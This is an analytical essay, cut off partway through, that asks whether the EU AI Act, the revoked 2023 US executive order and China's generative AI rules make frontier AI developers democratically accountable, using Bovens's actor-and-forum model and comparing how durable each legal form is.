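# Can the EU AI Act, the 2023 US executive order on AI and China's generative AI rules make frontier AI developers democratically accountable?

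## The three sets of rules and the governments behind them

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time. It can write software, translate, answer medical questions, and work for hours as an agent, a program that carries out a task with little supervision. Training one usually takes so much computing that few companies do it. These frontier developers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States and Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu in China. The best-known European developer is Mistral, in France. New models come out often. In July 2026 alone, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and xAI released Grok 4.5, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

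The company makes most of the decisions that shape such a model, and it does so before outsiders see anything. It chooses the training data and which abilities to strengthen. It decides which dangers to test for, how thoroughly to test for them, and what result would be bad enough to hold the model back. It also picks the release date, and it can choose to let only its own staff use the model. The public didn't elect the people who make these decisions, yet the decisions affect people who never signed up for the product. For example, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software is useful to anyone who wants to break into a hospital's network.

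Three governments have written rules that relate to these decisions. The European Union (EU) passed the AI Act. US President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, but it is no longer in force. China's internet regulator also issued measures in 2023 on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, sound or video. Whether rules like these can make the companies answer to the public depends partly on what the rules contain and partly on who made them.

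### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a decimal point. The rules use both this total and computing speed, which is measured in operations per second. Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) treated a computing cluster as large if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a training run of that size would take longer.

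Engineers often estimate the total computing used in training by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data comes to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Lawmakers like this number because a company can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. But it is only a rough proxy for those abilities, since better data or methods can produce a more capable model with the same computing. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 and the US order at 10^26, so this model would have exceeded the EU threshold but not the US one.

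### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state without separate national laws. It came into force in August 2024. Its drafters began with product safety law, under which a manufacturer must show that a product is safe before selling it. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024), the European Parliament then added a fundamental rights agenda, against pressure from the European Commission. The Act's main scheme sorts AI systems by use. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" uses and few on the rest.

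A frontier model fits badly into such a scheme because it has no single use. According to Chun and colleagues, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 caught European policymakers off guard. The negotiators added a separate track for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Providers of the most capable ones, called models with systemic risk, must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The AI Office, a new part of the Commission, supervises all providers of general-purpose models.

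The Act is in force in December 2026, though not all of it applies yet. The law firm Wilson Sonsini sets out the dates. Duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 for models that reached the EU market from that day on, and providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office could talk to companies during the first year but could not compel them until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. An amendment, the AI Omnibus, has pushed the main high-risk duties back to December 2027 and August 2028. That delay matters a good deal to a bank or a hospital that uses AI, but much less to a frontier developer, because it doesn't change the developer's duties as a model provider.

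### The 2023 US order

Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 order) was an instruction from the president to the federal government. Its stated purpose was to govern the development and use of AI "safely and responsibly", and it covered civil rights, workers, privacy, competition and the government's own use of AI. Chun and colleagues count more than 100 tasks for over 50 federal entities. Most of these were work for officials, such as writing guidelines, studying risks and hiring experts.

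One part of the order applied directly to frontier developers. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, to direct the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered large general models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, by automating cyberattacks or by evading human control. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards. Companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), how they protected those weights, and the results of their safety tests. They did not need permission to release a model.

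President Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, in one line of the list of 78 revocations in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Its design is still worth studying because the order called for information while a model was still in training or only planned.

### China's Interim Measures

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services are a departmental rule, the kind issued by individual ministries and regulators. Such rules rank below statutes, which come from the national legislature, and administrative regulations, which come from the State Council (the cabinet). Most of China's other binding AI rules are also departmental rules, issued by regulators under general laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy, according to the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. The lead author of the Interim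 Measures was the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data regulator. According to the order that opens the official text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (CAC, 2023), the CAC approved the measures at an internal meeting on 23 May 2023, and six other bodies consented, including the ministries for science, industry and public security. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023.

The first article of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in the English translation from AGORA, lists healthy development of the technology, national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens among its aims. A later article requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan, who studies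 Chinese AI policy, found that information control was a central goal of both the draft measures and China's two earlier rules on algorithms. The measures also contain real protections for users. For instance, people can demand the deletion of their personal data, and providers must run a complaints channel.

The measures regulate services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a company that develops a model without offering it to that public. If a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", its provider must carry out a security assessment and complete a filing with the regulator. The law firm White & Case interprets this as requiring both before launch.

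The measures, though called interim, still apply in December 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, lists 133 new filings for September and October and a total of 1,245 services to date. Local offices had registered another 955 applications that only call a model already on file. With this many filings and registrations, the procedure clearly covers far more than frontier models.

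### Who makes the rules, and where voters come in

The Commission, the EU's executive, normally proposes EU laws. National governments nominate the commissioners and the European Parliament approves them as a group; voters do not elect them. A proposal then goes to the Parliament, which citizens elect directly every five years, and to the Council of the EU, where ministers from the national governments sit. Both must approve the same text. Their negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI Act on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks.

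So elections enter the EU process twice, through the European vote and through the national votes that produce the ministers. The Parliament pressed for fundamental rights, and its influence shows in the final text. Chun and colleagues also describe lobbying over the text. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, openly sought exemptions that would help developers such as Mistral, which publish models for others to use, and large technology companies lobbied both publicly and privately. Unlike Macron, the companies do not have to face voters, and the law was supposed to bind some of them. Once a law is passed, power shifts toward the Commission, because its AI Office does the supervising.

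The US Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress. A bill becomes law when the House and the Senate pass it and the president signs it, or when Congress overrides a veto. Voters elect the whole House every two years and about a third of the Senate at the same time. Statutes often leave the detail to federal agencies, which write binding regulations. Voters choose the president every four years through the Electoral College. The president can direct most of those agencies by executive order, but only within powers that the Constitution or a statute gives.

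Biden's order took that last route, and Congress never voted on it. The order drew on the Defense Production Act, which Congress had passed some seventy years before anyone trained a frontier model. Its reach was limited even inside the government. Its definition of "agency" left out the independent regulatory agencies, which have more distance from the White House, and on critical infrastructure it could only encourage them to act. The order was, however, subject to elections. Trump promised during the campaign to rescind it, as Frazier (2025) notes in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, and did so after he won. The revocation therefore had about as good a democratic warrant as the order itself. Trump notified Congress in a formal report to the Speaker of the House, which the White House document includes. The report is dated 17 March 2025, almost two months after the revocation,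 and cites statutes on emergency powers because Biden's order had amended an older declaration of national emergency.

China has no competitive national elections. Citizens vote directly only for the people's congresses of townships and counties. Each level then elects the one above it, up to the National People's Congress, which passes statutes. The Chinese Communist Party controls the whole process. Most AI rules have not gone through that congress. According to Sheehan's 2026 analysis, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, almost all of them come from ministries, the CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, while higher bodies give direction and approval. Sheehan adds that "the real political power lies with the Party", which works through reporting lines and party committees inside state bodies.

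The CAC shows how close party and state are. It is a state regulator and, under another name, the office of a party commission on cyberspace. Xi Jinping used to chair the commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs it now. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces how a 2018 reorganisation placed the CAC under the party's Central Committee and outside the State Council's system. The web page with the November 2026 filing notice still carries both names at the bottom.

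Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* identifies the main actors in shaping the rules as mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies, with only occasional guidance from party leaders. The CAC also publishes drafts for comment, usually for 30 days. The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures required training data and output to be "true and accurate", which no chatbot could guarantee. The final text requires only "effective measures" to improve accuracy. Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* (2023) describes this change and several other concessions to industry.

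The comments may have partly achieved that. But the draft had come from the CAC alone, while the final version also carried the NDRC's name. Sheehan reports that by then China's leaders, alarmed at how far the country had fallen behind the United States, had given the NDRC a coordinating role in AI policy. Industrial policy may have had more influence than public opinion, though it is hard to separate their effects from outside. A national AI law would at least bring the subject before the legislature. Merits & Tree reported that in July 2026 the NDRC called for faster work on one.

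| Instrument | Issuer | Core duty for developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Document general-purpose models; for models with systemic risk, also evaluate them, reduce risks and report serious incidents | In force; the AI Office has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026 |
| 2023 order (Executive Order 14110) | President of the United States | Report training plans, protection of model weights and safety test results to the federal government | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
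| Interim Measures | CAC, with the consent of six other state bodies | Keep out illegal content; for services that can sway public opinion, carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator | In force since 15 August 2023 |

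## Defining democratic accountability so that it can be tested

Voters had some influence on the AI Act and the 2023 order, and almost none on the Interim Measures. But even elected lawmakers can write rules that companies can safely ignore, so a test of democratic accountability also has to define what it means for a frontier developer to answer to the public. People use the word "accountability" loosely. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed a narrower meaning that one can check against the facts.

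### Actor and forum

In this narrow sense, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Suppose a developer releases a model that helps someone break into a hospital's network. A regulator demands the results of the company's pre-release tests, and the law requires the company to hand them over and explain why it released the model. Officials question the people who approved the release, then decide whether the testing was good enough. If it wasn't, they can fine the company or order changes. All of these steps must be possible for the company to be accountable to the regulator. If the company can choose whether to explain itself, or if officials can read the results but can't act on them, the relationship falls short of accountability.

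For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely providing information, so the forum doesn't have to punish anyone. Besides fines, the consequences can be a veto or the damage to someone's reputation when they have to explain themselves in front of television cameras. The forum can also rely on others to apply the pressure, as an ombudsman who exposes a failure usually relies on parliament.

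Courts, parliaments, inspectors, professional bodies and interest groups can all be forums, and they apply different standards. A court considers whether the company broke the law, while a parliamentary committee may care more about whether the decision was wise. It is also hard to identify who should answer to these forums, because dozens of people contribute to the release of a model and an outsider can rarely tell who was responsible for what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. The simplest solution is to hold the whole organisation to account, and the three sets of rules mostly do this.

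Bovens was writing about public bodies, whose powers come from the public, whereas a frontier developer's powers come from its investors, engineers and computers. Applying his model to companies therefore extends it, and works only where a law creates the obligation that a public body would already have.

### The chain from voters to developers

An accountability relationship is democratic when the forum itself answers to voters through a chain of accountability. Nothing described so far requires this, since a king can also be a forum.

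Bovens describes representative government as a chain of delegation. Voters give power to their representatives, who pass much of it on to ministers, who pass much of theirs on to civil servants and agencies. Each group answers to the one that gave it power, and voters can vote their representatives out. An AI law adds the developer to the end of this chain, which in its shortest form runs from voters to a legislature, then to a regulator, then to the developer.

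Democratic accountability depends on a chain of control that runs from voters through government to developers, and it can break at any link. In the EU, the links between voters and the AI Office were in place before the Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, but until then voters had little hold over a company that refused to cooperate. In the United States, the chain ran through the president and bypassed Congress, so it lasted only as long as the president wanted it to. In China, the Cyberspace Administration has strong control over developers because it can demand an assessment before a service reaches the public, but citizens cannot vote out the government it answers to.

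Democratic accountability fails if any one link is broken, however strong the others are. If a regulator questions developers every week but answers to no elected body, the developers are accountable, but not democratically. An elected parliament can't hold them accountable either if its regulator has no power.

Bovens's democratic test is how far an arrangement lets democratically legitimate bodies monitor conduct and get it changed to suit their preferences. His two other tests are whether the arrangement prevents abuses of power and whether it helps officials learn from their mistakes. The tests can conflict. For example, a court that annuls a regulator's fine protects a company against abuse, but it also overrules a body that may be closer to the voters. Bovens thought EU agencies were doing better on preventing abuse than on democracy, because courts and ombudsmen watched them while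 their links to elected bodies remained very indirect. This concern is also relevant to the AI Office, which sits inside an unelected Commission.

### Transparency, safety, access and consultation

Developers often publish long documents about the abilities and risks of a new model. These are useful because a forum can't do much without information. But this transparency doesn't oblige a developer to answer questions or respond to criticism, and no particular body has to read the documents and reach a judgement.

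Safety also differs from accountability, because it concerns results. A developer might test its models carefully and still answer to nobody, while an accountable developer might release a harmful model because the forum made a mistake or the public accepted a risk that most engineers would have refused. Similarly, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) argue in *Democratising AI* that legitimacy requires people to accept that the process was fair and well-considered, but not to agree that the decision was the best one.

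Companies add to the confusion by using "democratising AI" to mean giving more people access to it. Seger and colleagues separate four meanings of the phrase: wider use, wider participation in development, a wider distribution of profits, and shared control over decisions about AI. Only the last is about governance, and it can conflict with the others, because a public that controlled these decisions might restrict access. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them within about a week. The leak gave far more people access to the model without giving the public any more say over Meta.

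A company's own consultation of the public is the hardest case to separate from accountability. Several developers have run one, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a scale for judging them. At level 0 the company decides alone. At level 1 the public's views inform the decision, and at level 2 the public's proposal takes effect unless the company vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance. At level 3 the result is binding. At level 4 a binding process starts automatically when some condition is met, such as the company preparing to deploy a new model. At level 5 the democratic system also controls when and how to use such processes.

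Most of what companies have tried is at level 1. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model to follow. Anthropic edited the results slightly, trained a research model on them, and later used one of the principles to train a model it released. Meta's Community Forums on AI are also meant to be representative, but they too only inform the company's choices. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 because its rulings on individual posts bind the company. It is much closer to a forum in Bovens's sense, but it was not designed to represent the public.

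In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to design procedures for public input. Moats and Ganguly (2024) interviewed some of the teams for *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* and identified several unspoken assumptions in the programme, including that participation has to work at a very large scale, and that it should concern a single model and produce abstract principles on which people agree. People can easily agree on a principle such as "be fair", but it is hard to hold anyone to it. Such a principle also gives the public no say over whether to build the model at all.

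Bovens does not count even a well-run consultation as accountability, because it provides input before a decision instead of judgement afterwards. In these exercises, the company also picks the question and decides what to do with the answer. They may well improve the models, but they don't give anyone outside the company the power to hold it to account.

### Input, process and output

Political scientists, drawing on the work of Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt, distinguish three sources of legitimacy. One is input legitimacy, which depends on who had a say. The AI Act has some input legitimacy because the elected European Parliament had to approve it.

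Process legitimacy depends on how decision-makers reach their decisions, including whether they are open and hear all sides. Canada's proposed AI and Data Act shows how process legitimacy can fail in a country with an elected parliament. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a study of AI regulation in five jurisdictions, reports an analysis which found that 216 of the 253 stakeholders consulted on the bill came from business. Parliament would still have had to pass the bill, but its vote would not have made the consultation balanced.

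Output legitimacy depends on whether a rule's results serve people. China's Interim Measures can have some of it when users get their personal data deleted, even though no voter approved the measures.

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that judging AI rules by their results alone treats the goals as already settled and ignores who settled them. This objection is strong here because, if good results were enough, a developer with useful products and a clean safety record could claim to be as legitimate as a parliament.

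### Whether to democratise AI development at all

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. In *We need to democratize AI*, Hélène Landemore and John Tasioulas describe the episode as a failure of accountability, because four board members made a decision of great importance to the company and the rest of the world and explained it only in vague terms. OpenAI's non-profit structure was supposed to put humanity's interests first. Landemore and Tasioulas argue that the board gave way so easily partly because it lacked legitimacy, and that state regulation is too slow to do the job instead. They propose citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people selected by lot hear from experts, deliberate and reach a decision.

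The diagnosis is the weak point, because nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and that threat would have worked as well against an assembly of citizens. An assembly might have had a better claim to be obeyed, but someone would still have had to enforce its decisions. A statute could provide for enforcement, but the assembly would then depend on the slow-moving state after all.

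In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the general call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that these decisions don't need that kind of legitimation. He also argues that broad participation duplicates existing institutions and uses up resources in ways that create injustice, and that the public has moral blind spots. He considers participation the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate the call.

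The best reply to the first objection is to narrow the claim. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for sharing power is stronger when a decision burdens third parties, when those people can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of sharing it. A decision about a chatbot's tone of voice falls well short of these conditions. A decision to release a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks probably meets all three, since a hospital patient can't opt out of other people using it.

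Ovadya and colleagues answer the concern about duplication by arguing that government action is crucial but insufficient, because companies are closer to the relevant information, can act faster than regulators, and have products that cross borders. These reasons show that existing institutions leave gaps, but not that public participation inside companies would fill them. The results so far, mostly at level 1, are not very encouraging.

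The objection about cost looks weaker. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper about AI in public spaces, points out that cities already pay for consultations on physical infrastructure. It proposes scaling consultation to the risk and comparing its cost with that of a harmful deployment. It also responds to the worry that citizens lack expertise by proposing that they set the objectives and the acceptable risks and leave the technical parameters to experts. That division is harder to maintain for a frontier model, because deciding which test result makes a model too dangerous to release is both a technical question and a question about acceptable risk. Citizens could still decide, but they would need a lot of help, and whoever provided it would have considerable influence.

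In *How to really democratize AI*, Annette Zimmermann admits that democratic institutions are highly imperfect but argues that control by corporate boards and tech elites is worse. This comparison is plausible, though she asserts it more than she demonstrates it. She would repair democracy's failings, for example by strengthening investigative journalism. She also thinks that the belief that democratic control is impossible is self-fulfilling, because a passive public leaves power where it is. In the later *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue that eight sceptical arguments are misconceived, but accept that democratisation may have real drawbacks.

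With his last objection, Himmelreich proposes an alternative, which is to make the administrative and executive bodies that already make collective decisions more democratic. So he isn't defending companies' freedom to do as they like, and someone who is sceptical of citizens' assemblies can still want a working chain of accountability from voters to developers. The two sides disagree mainly about whether that chain is enough.

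Erman and Furendal argue that technology companies cannot democratise themselves. A "democratic agent", in their terms, makes decisions on behalf of others who have authorised it to do so, either directly, as when citizens elect the European Parliament, or indirectly, as when elected governments appoint commissioners. Nobody has authorised a technology company in either way. Even a company that faithfully passed on the public's concerns would have appointed itself to that role. At most, it can be an "agent of democracy", which strengthens values such as openness but does not gain any right to decide for others.

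A parliament could in principle later give a developer's public assembly a mandate, as the Geneva Conventions gave the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor humanitarian law. Erman and Furendal, who also discuss the Red Cross, note that states usually choose organisations with a moral mission for such roles, not companies with products to sell. Even with such a mandate, the assembly's authority would come from the parliament, so the company would not have made itself democratic.

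### Which public counts

A model trained in California can be used in Nairobi on the day it is released. This raises what political theorists call the boundary problem, which is that someone has to define who the people are before the people can decide anything. One principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. For a frontier model that could mean most of humanity, and no institution exists through which most of humanity could question a company. A narrower principle gives a say only to those whom the decision coerces. This fits laws well, since states force people to obey them, but it excludes a person in Nairobi whose bank loses money to AI-assisted fraud.

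Seger and colleagues note that existing democratic structures only work for decisions that stay within the borders of democratic societies. One alternative they discuss is deliberation by a representative sample of the world's population, and Meta has run a nearly global process. This could show a company what an informed world public might think, but the company could disregard the verdict because no world legislature exists to act on it.

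For now, national and European laws are the only instruments that can impose consequences. They reach across borders to some extent. The AI Act applies to American developers that offer their models in the EU, so European voters have a little influence over companies in San Francisco. For similar influence, Kenyan voters would need a Kenyan law and a market large enough to matter to those companies. The fair test of each of the three regimes is whether it makes developers accountable to the public that lives under it, though all three leave out most of the people affected.

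### Accountability to a ruling party

China's government says that China is a democracy. Xi Jinping began to speak of "whole-process people's democracy" in 2019, and the State Council set out the idea in a December 2021 white paper, *China: Democracy That Works*. The paper argues that voters elsewhere are ignored once they have voted, whereas Chinese citizens take part throughout, in local elections, consultation, decision-making, management and oversight. It also argues that people should judge a democracy by whether it solves their problems.

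Few Europeans vote in European Parliament elections based on candidates' views on AI. Chinese officials also face a kind of accountability, since party superiors can question them, judge them and end their careers. Such a system can meet all of Bovens's conditions.

The Chinese Communist Party decides whom to consult, on which subjects, and what to do with the replies, and no vote can remove it. Citizens who think that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is too hard on speech, or too lenient with a favoured company, can submit a comment or a complaint, but they can't replace the people to whom the CAC reports. Erman and Furendal define democratic governance as giving those affected a direct or indirect say "on equal terms", which a system with one permanent ruling party doesn't do. The Interim Measures weaken accountability further by keeping subversive content out of chatbots' answers,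 because citizens need unfavourable information about their rulers in order to judge them. A Chinese developer may well have to answer more questions before a launch than an American one, but it answers them to the party-state, so it isn't democratically accountable.

### An earlier comparison of the three regimes

Chun and colleagues compared the three governments in 2024, largely by the politics behind their rules. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* is more systematic. Its authors coded the AI Act, the 2023 order, the Interim Measures and two bills from Canada and Brazil, and checked their readings with regulators and independent experts. They used eleven criteria: adoption status, novelty, the maturity of a jurisdiction's digital law, reach, enforcement, sanctions, operationalisation (standards, audits and technical expertise), international cooperation, stakeholder consultation, whether the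 rules apply before or after harm occurs, and whether they target technologies or uses. The ratings are descriptions in words and there is no overall score. The findings that bear most on accountability are these:

| Criterion | AI Act | 2023 order | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement body | New AI Office, with national authorities | Existing agencies, plus a new AI Safety Institute without binding powers | CAC |
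| Third-party audits | Not explicitly mentioned | None | None |
| Sanctions | Fines and orders to stop | None of its own | Penalties under other laws; suspension of a service |
| Civil society's role in drafting | Consulted; effect on the text unclear | Not directly included | None known |
| Companies' role in drafting | Consulted; effect on the text unclear | Not directly included | Some; extent unclear |
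| Requirements before harm occurs | High | Some, including for the largest models | High |
| Requirements or remedies afterwards | Medium | Indirect | High |

China gets the highest ratings for control, both before and after the fact, and the lowest for civil society's involvement. This fits Bovens's view that control is a broader idea than accountability. A government can control a company by giving it orders, without any procedure in which the company explains itself. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* also raises the concern that the CAC itself works without transparent checks and balances.

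The EU does best on participation, but the evidence is thin. The study credits the AI Act with more robust participation by civil society, yet it found no public data on how anyone's input had changed the text. It could observe mostly that people had opportunities to comment. It calls participation one of the most opaque things it tried to assess, and warns that groups that have to fund their own participation will lose out to industry.

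The criteria also leave out some things that matter for testing democratic accountability. The consultation criterion covers how a law is made, but not whether anyone can question the regulator afterwards. The adoption criterion records whether a rule exists without considering how easily the next government can revoke it, as happened to the 2023 order before the comparison was published.

### Six questions

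A better test has to cover every link in the chain as well as time. These six questions do that, and if a regime fails badly on any one of them, good answers to the others can't make up for it.

1. Does the rule last? A developer owes no explanation under a rule that a new government has cancelled.
2. Whom does it cover? The rule has to reach the companies that train frontier models, including foreign ones and those that keep their best models for internal use.
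3. What must developers disclose, and can anyone check it? A forum that has to take the company's word for everything can't judge its conduct.
4. What follows a breach? There must be consequences that a very rich company would want to avoid, and someone with the power and the will to impose them.
5. Can the public change the rule and question the regulator? This concerns the upper links of the chain, where voters and their representatives hold the regulator itself to account.
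6. Does it act in time? Accountability in Bovens's sense looks back at what someone has already done, and nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them.

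## Choosing between a statute, a presidential order and an administrative regulation

The first of the six questions is whether a rule lasts. That depends heavily on its legal form, because the form determines who has to agree to any change. The AI Act is a statute, the 2023 order was a presidential order, and the Interim Measures are an administrative regulation.

### Who can make a rule and who can undo it

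To amend or repeal the AI Act, the Commission, the Parliament and the Council must agree, as they did to pass it. Approval in the Council normally requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A new French government therefore can't exempt the French developer Mistral from the Act by itself. The Commission can adjust a few details without new legislation, including the training compute threshold, but the Parliament or the Council can block these changes.

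Amending the Act is slow but feasible. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties it postponed were due to begin. People who disliked the delay could at least read the proposal and see how their representatives voted on it.

A US president can issue an executive order alone, and a successor can revoke it on the first day in office. The order binds officials, but it can bind a private company only under a power the president already has. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in 1952, when it ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because no statute allowed it.

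China's departmental rules bind companies directly. But they must implement a higher law, and under the Legislation Law they can't add to citizens' duties without a basis in one. This is why the Interim Measures open by citing the statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The CAC and the six bodies that issued the measures with it can amend them on their own, and the State Council can change or annul them.

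| Legal form | Who must agree | Who can undo it | How it binds companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation (AI Act) | Commission proposes; Parliament and Council approve | The same three bodies; the EU's Court of Justice can annul it | Directly |
| US executive order (2023 order) | The president | Any later president; Congress, by statute; the courts | Only through powers in an existing statute |
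| Chinese departmental rule (Interim Measures) | The CAC and six other state bodies | The same bodies; the State Council | Directly, within limits set by higher laws |

The Interim Measures have lasted more than three years and the 2023 order lasted less than fifteen months, although the measures are legally almost as easy to change. Such rules are fragile only if power changes hands, which hasn't happened in China. This stability makes the measures more predictable for developers, but it is hard to count as a democratic strength because it comes from the absence of competitive elections.

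### Why the 2023 order rested on the Defense Production Act

Congress had passed no AI law that let Biden demand information from AI companies, so his executive order used the Defense Production Act. Congress passed that law early in the Korean War to let the government direct industry towards military needs.

Under the Act, a president can make a company accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. Trump used this power on General Motors in 2020 to get ventilators. A president can also lend money or promise purchases to expand production. The 2023 order relied on a less well-known provision, section 705, which lets the president require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

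Section 705 lets the government collect information only for the Act's own purposes, which include studying whether American industry can support the national defence. The Commerce Department had long used it to survey industries that supply the armed forces. Biden's drafters tried to fit the reporting duty to the Act's purposes. Its stated aim was to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for defence and critical infrastructure.

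Critics of the order, mostly Republicans and free-market groups, argued that this stretched the law too far. The Defense Production Act is about securing supplies. The government asks a steelmaker how much steel it can produce because the army may need it. The 2023 order instead required developers to report regularly on whether their products were dangerous, even if they sold nothing to the armed forces. If section 705 allows that, a president could demand regular safety reports from almost any industry with some link to infrastructure without asking Congress. The Supreme Court had also become less willing to accept new uses of old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides questions of vast economic and political significance.

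The wording of the Defense Production Act supported the order's defenders. Section 705 is broad, and the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. They could also argue that a duty to report is mild. Their case is good for questions about how a company protects its model weights, since theft by a foreign government is a defence matter on any reading. It is weaker for the duty to report every large training run a company plans. No court had ruled on the argument when Trump revoked the order.

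The choice of statute also limited what the order could contain. The Defense Production Act has no licensing scheme for new products, which helps to explain why the order didn't create one. Section 705 protects information that a company asks the government to keep confidential, unless the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defence. The reports therefore went to officials, and voters would rarely have seen them. Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it. When Biden signed the order, the expiry date was 30 September 2025, so even a successor who supported the order would have needed a vote in Congress to keep the reporting power beyond that date.

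### What survived the revocation

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a more durable option, a regulation that would have put the order's reporting duty on a quarterly schedule, but it never finalized the proposal. A final regulation would have stayed in force after the order was revoked, until the department repealed it. To repeal a regulation, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that a court can review. The Defense Production Act relaxes that procedure for rules issued under it, so the protection would have been weaker than usual, but removing the duty would still have taken more than including the order in a list of revoked orders.

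On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking the 2023 order, Trump signed another, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy. It also told officials to review everything their agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any action that conflicted with the new aim.

The compulsory part of Biden's AI policy did not outlast his presidency. The main survivor was the AI Safety Institute, which his Commerce Department had set up to test models by agreement with their developers and which had no power to compel anyone. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) notes that the government has since renamed it twice, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still belongs to the Commerce Department, and it kept signing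 up companies. *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* (giga.law) reports that the three companies agreed to let it examine early versions of their models before release.

### The June 2026 order

By spring 2026 the administration had a reason to look at models before their release. Anthropic's Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that it had worried Washington and Brussels since April. On 2 June Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

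The order covers models based on their capabilities rather than the computing used to make them. Officials must develop classified tests of cyber capabilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes the designation. Officials also had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who can use the model early, for instance to fix weaknesses in their own networks.

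The order allows this access for up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners", which can happen well before public release. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* instead places the 30 days before public release. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, an earlier draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14.

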